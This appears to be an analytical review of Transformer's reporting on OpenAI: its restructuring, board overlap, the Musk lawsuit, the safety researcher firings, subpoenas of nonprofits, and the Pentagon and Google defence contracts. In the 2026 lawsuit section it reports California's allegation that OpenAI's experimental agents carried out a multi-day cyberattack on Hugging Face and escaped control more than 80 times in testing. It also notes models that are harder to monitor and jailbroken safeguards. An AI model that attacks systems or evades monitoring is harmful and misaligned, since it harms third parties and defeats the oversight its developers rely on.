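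OpenAI did need capital, but that justifies simplifying its governance more than it justifies removing the caps on investors' returns. The economist Luigi Zingales argued that a limit of 100 times an investor's money hardly restricts fundraising. Lovely added that the caps only matter if OpenAI succeeds on a huge scale. If investors insisted on removing them, they presumably thought such success was possible, so the nonprofit gave up something valuable.

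This still doesn't show that 26% was too little. Jennings made fair treatment of the nonprofit one of the three aims of her review and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. California accepted the deal partly because it relied on OpenAI's own statement that the terms were fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Transformer mentioned neither the bank nor the basis of California's decision. Both regulators had access to confidential information and decided not to object, which counts in OpenAI's favour. But Delaware's announcement includes no valuation, and OpenAI hasn't published the details of the old caps, so outsiders can't check the price. Not For Private Gain thought it unlikely that the shares and warrant were worth as much as what the nonprofit had given up.

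### One set of directors, two boards

Transformer's other doubt in the explainer was that almost the same people sat on both boards. The exception was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and sits only on the Foundation's board. Transformer added that the directors "largely defer to Altman", a claim that is much harder to check than who sits on a board.

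OpenAI called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Not For Private Gain called the deal a substantial improvement on the original plan but still contrary to OpenAI's mission. Four people signed its assessment, including Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley. They largely agreed with Transformer about the overlap between the boards. They argued that a director has different duties on each board, and that if most directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove them is "effectively meaningless".

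The attorneys general tried to reduce the problem. They required the Foundation to have a second director who served only on its board within a year, a deadline that passed on 28 October 2026. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duties, although the company's chief compliance officer helps to provide it. Most of the company's directors must also be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Obsolete argued that four of the original eight were plausibly not independent. One was Altman, and the other three ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or could benefit from its work.

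Todor Markov, another former employee, was more optimistic than the coalition. He pointed out that the Foundation's directors have a legal duty to its mission, and that the attorneys general can enforce that duty even if the same people sit on both boards. This is a good answer in theory, but enforcement depends on officials learning about a bad decision and being willing to sue over it.

The committee is a stronger safeguard than the board as a whole, since Kolter has no duty to the company's shareholders and can attend all its board meetings. Not For Private Gain considered the veto the most important change from the original plan. But it noted that an unpublished document from September 2024 defines some of the committee's powers, and that part-time directors can't supervise thousands of employees without staff and outside experts. The coalition also noticed something Transformer missed,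 which is that the warrant gives the Foundation extra shares only if OpenAI grows tenfold within 15 years, so the body that can stop a risky release has a financial reason to allow it.

The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release. This is weak evidence either way, because the committee could have demanded changes in private, and the agreement with California doesn't require OpenAI to publish its decisions.

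### The lawsuits of 2026

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, had also asked the courts to intervene. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. On 18 May 2026, a jury found that he had waited too long to sue. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the nine jurors deliberated for two hours. Their finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it.

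OpenAI won the case, but the jury didn't decide whether the restructuring was fair. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, as The Decoder (2026) reported. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk's donations weren't specific enough to create such a trust. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also repeatedly pointed out that the Foundation's stake was now worth about $200 billion. The stake grew because OpenAI's valuation rose, which also made everyone else's shares more valuable. Musk said he would appeal, but the judge suggested he would struggle, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Fortune, 2026).

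Later that month EyesOnOpenAI, another coalition critical of the restructuring, asked Bonta to revisit his agreement. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and a check on whether the Foundation was keeping its commitments.

On 16 November 2026, Bonta announced a lawsuit against both the Foundation and the company over a different matter, a cyberattack that OpenAI's experimental AI agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October 2025, he had said that the concessions he secured would ensure that "safety will be prioritized", in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

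The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure conditions with constant monitoring. The state calls those assurances misleading and says OpenAI broke its internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators the details. No court has ruled on these allegations. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, asked OpenAI for comment but reported no reply.

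California is suing under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not for breach of the restructuring agreement, and the complaint's opening summary doesn't mention that agreement. The summary also doesn't distinguish the Foundation's conduct from the company's, since it calls both "OpenAI". Bonta would not have needed the agreement to bring these claims, and it expressly left his other legal rights intact.

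The agreement gives the Safety and Security Committee oversight of how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, which includes the testing that led to the July attack. It also commits OpenAI to giving the attorney general "timely information about its operations". If OpenAI withheld as much as California alleges, the regular meetings were a much less effective way to get information than a subpoena.

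## What has Transformer reported about departures and disputes?

Much of what the public knows about safety disagreements inside OpenAI comes from people who have left, many of them in 2024. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever started his own company, and another co-founder, John Schulman, went to Anthropic. So did Jan Leike, a close colleague of Sutskever's, who said safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. He said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

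In March 2026, Transformer published *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, a profile of OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, by the freelance journalist Issie Lapowsky. A former OpenAI employee, who asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation, told Lapowsky that Lehane's growing influence played a role in some safety-focused colleagues' decisions to leave. Lapowsky also cited Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left in October 2024 and wrote publicly that the limits on publishing his work had "become too much". OpenAI declined to comment on individual departures but said it valued technical staff's input on policy.

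Brundage and Kokotajlo both support the complaint about publishing, and both spoke under their own names. The claim about Lehane comes from a single unnamed person, and it can't explain most of the 2024 exits, because Lehane didn't take charge of policy until August of that year.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI has also forced safety researchers out. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which relied on a report in The Information. In autumn 2026 it made a similar accusation against Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported the company's explanation on 1 October, and the three published a letter disputing it a week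 later.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that OpenAI gave him no more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The three also worried that OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI told NPR that it had not abandoned the commitment (*Fired OpenAI employees question the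 company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

These accounts don't entirely contradict each other, because Korbak's job could have included talking to METR and he could still have sent it something that OpenAI's rules didn't allow. OpenAI has not made public what he shared or what the rules were, so outsiders can't judge whether he broke them. It is asking people to trust its own investigation of staff who were helping an outside body examine its failures. SB 53 protects some employees who report safety problems, but whether it would cover these three depends on the same undisclosed details.

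Nolan (2026) concluded in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, since METR published a detailed report on the July attack. But METR could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it to, and researchers who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

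Transformer led its 9 October weekly briefing, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), with the firings. The opening summary quoted Balesni's belief that OpenAI had fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", but didn't include OpenAI's explanation. The same issue quoted an essay in The Atlantic by David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI's safety team. Robinson thought former colleagues worked hard and tried to make good choices, but that the company was rushing from launch to launch without enough care. Robinson argued that frontier developers should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports. Balesni and Robinson both made their statements publicly.

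Transformer had published its own reporting a month earlier, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September. Celia Ford reported that the model was much harder to monitor than its predecessors and that OpenAI employees were "deeply concerned", according to Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*. Ford's report shows that employees were worried about monitoring, the subject of Balesni's work, before the dismissals gave three former employees a grievance. It doesn't explain why OpenAI fired anyone.

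### Subpoenas to nonprofits

OpenAI has also used its lawyers against outside critics. In August 2025, during its court fight with Musk, it subpoenaed Encode, a small AI safety nonprofit, and separately Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to Calvin's home. Encode had filed a brief in the case opposing OpenAI's restructuring, and it supported SB 53. OpenAI demanded documents about Calvin's communications with Musk, including any about that bill. Krietzberg (2025) recounted in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* that Calvin described the experience in a widely shared October post. Days later, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits.

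Transformer's briefing that week, *A deal not worth making*, summarised NBC's findings in a few lines and added no reporting. It mentioned that the targets included the 76-year-old San Francisco Foundation, and quoted Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the subpoenas "an attempt to bully nonprofit critics". It should have disclosed that Transformer's publisher had a connection to the story, but didn't. The NBC report appears to be the one by a Tarbell fellow that later led OpenAI to complain to NBC.

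OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation". Musk was suing OpenAI and Encode had intervened on his side of the argument, so OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably ask whether he was funding Encode. Calvin said he wasn't. Encode had received money from the Future of Life Institute, which had previously received money from Musk, but that remote link doesn't explain why OpenAI needed documents about a California safety bill.

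Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected publicly. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he wrote that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but warned against methods that would turn OpenAI into "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". OpenAI later disbanded his team of seven and made him "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. No public evidence connects that decision to his criticism.

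### The Lehane profile

Lapowsky's profile covered the subpoenas as part of a longer account of how OpenAI began to fight its opponents. Lehane worked in the Clinton White House, helped Airbnb resist local housing rules, and set up Fairshake, a political fund that spent heavily against politicians critical of cryptocurrency. In August 2024 he became OpenAI's head of global policy, replacing Anna Makanju, who had led a much friendlier approach to lawmakers.

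Lapowsky spoke to 18 people, including former OpenAI employees, former colleagues of Lehane's and politicians. Many asked for anonymity, but several critics and admirers went on the record. The former employee who discussed the departures also said that Makanju's move was involuntary and that the policy team behaved "like a bulldog, attacking bills that people actually supported". The main example was SB 1047, the earlier California safety bill. OpenAI replied that it had opposed the bill before Lehane took over policy. Lapowsky also reported that Kwon had told staff they could sign a letter supporting the bill, which suggests that OpenAI tolerated open disagreement at the time.

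Lapowsky acknowledged that Lehane's role in specific tactics was often hard to establish. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's role in his death. OpenAI's lawyers asked for the extended family's mental health records and for guest lists from his memorial service. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, thought the requests resembled political opposition research, but he had no evidence that Lehane was involved. OpenAI said he wasn't. It also said that its legal team, not Lehane, controlled the subpoenas to nonprofits.

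Lehane's own statements are better evidence. In a talk at Amherst College, he argued that opponents should not be able to attack "without having to pay some type of price", at least by having their motives and backers exposed. OpenAI's treatment of its critics is consistent with that advice, though this doesn't prove that he directed it. OpenAI did not make Lehane available for an interview, but its spokesperson said his aim was to make sure AI's disruption "works to people's benefit".

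Lapowsky disclosed that the Future of Life Institute had funded both Encode and Tarbell, which the October briefing had not done. (Transformer has since announced that it is leaving Tarbell to become an independent organisation, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of*, told readers.)

Lehane also helped shape Leading the Future, a political fund that raised $125 million in 2025 to oppose state AI regulation and the politicians behind it. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. He told Lapowsky that the fund had announced its campaign against him so early to frighten others. By October 2026 the fund was in trouble. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found from the fund's official filings that it had received no new donations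 in the previous quarter, while groups favouring AI safety had become major spenders.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

Hashim's article on OpenAI's military contract, published a day before the Lehane profile, relied much less on anonymous accounts. In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful use" of its models, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Hashim quoted The New York Times, which reported that the talks failed over commercial data the government can buy in bulk about Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and demanded that military contractors stop working with it.

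OpenAI announced its own deal the same day, 27 February. Altman said the Pentagon had accepted safety limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios's *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026). In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI claimed the deal had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments".

OpenAI also claimed that the deal stopped the Pentagon from using its models for mass domestic surveillance. Hashim called that claim "misleading at best" in Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. He focused on a clause that OpenAI had made public, which barred "unconstrained monitoring of US persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". He found three gaps in it:

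- The government might not consider commercially available data "private information". The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk smartphone location data and didn't think it needed a warrant.
- Almost any limit on the monitoring could mean that it was no longer "unconstrained".
- "As consistent with these authorities" tied the ban to existing law, which the government already used to justify buying the data.

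Hashim put these points to OpenAI. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, had claimed that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" for this kind of surveillance. The agency's statement to Congress is strong evidence against that claim. She then conceded that OpenAI couldn't stop an agency from buying commercial data, but said the contract still imposed a binding ban on mass domestic surveillance. When Hashim asked where the contract said so, she didn't respond. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, couldn't point to a clause either. He said both sides interpreted the contract as banning bulk analysis of Americans' data, and that OpenAI would give more details in the coming days.

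OpenAI also said it could build limits into the models themselves and send its own engineers to work with the Pentagon. Hashim acknowledged that the engineers might give OpenAI a better view of how the military used its models than Anthropic would have had. But he doubted that the technical limits would hold. The UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every system it tested, and OpenAI had also accepted "all lawful use". If a safeguard blocked something lawful, whether the safeguard or the permission came first would depend on the contract's wording, which the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman pointed out wasn't public.

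Hashim's reading of the clause is persuasive, especially since two OpenAI employees, speaking under their own names, couldn't identify a better one. His suggestion that OpenAI might not want to resist the Pentagon is weaker. He based it on Mulligan's work in the Obama White House and a board member's past job running the National Security Agency, which are weak evidence of what either would do now. He also had no evidence that anyone had used OpenAI's models for surveillance.

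OpenAI soon updated the agreement to bar deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. This closes much of the gap Hashim had identified, but people could still argue about what counts as deliberate, and it is hard for outsiders to check whether a ban is followed in a classified setting.

### Google's agreement

Google signed a similar deal on 27 April 2026, allowing the Pentagon to use its models on classified work for "any lawful governmental purpose". That day, more than 600 employees sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter urging him to refuse. They argued that Google could not know how the military used its technology in classified work, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

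Ford reported the reaction inside the company three days later, in Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. An anonymous Google DeepMind researcher told her that senior managers had repeatedly insisted Google wouldn't give in to the Pentagon, and had urged staff to trust them. Employees learned of the signing from news stories shared in group chats. Ford supported this account with contract wording and public posts by DeepMind scientists Andreas Kirsch and Alex Turner. Kirsch called the safety language "meaningless weasel words".

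Google's contract says the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI wrote on X that "should not" creates no enforceable duty, unlike "shall not". The contract also gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Bullock thought it also appeared to require Google to remove technical safeguards that interfered with lawful uses, which would make it weaker than OpenAI's contract.

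Ford wrote that Google's management had not commented, and didn't say whether she had asked for comment. But Miller (2026) reported in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, had defended the contract two days before Ford's article appeared. Fortune (2026) described the company's tone as defiant.

Turner later resigned, and in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) he confirmed that senior management had insisted Google wouldn't sign. Ford's most important claim now has a named source, but Turner could have been her anonymous source, so his account may not be independent confirmation. He also described sending DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal with alternative contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, and Turner says it then sat unattended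 until Google signed.

His account also suggests that "blindsided" is too strong. Turner had warned colleagues in February that Google was reportedly close to a deal, and 600 people had signed a letter opposing the negotiations. They were surprised that Google signed despite its managers' assurances, and that nobody told them. In 2018, staff protests had led Google to leave Project Maven, a military project that used AI to analyse drone footage, but this time the contract stood. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons, left the company in the summer, but Turner found no public evidence that the Pentagon deal was the reason.
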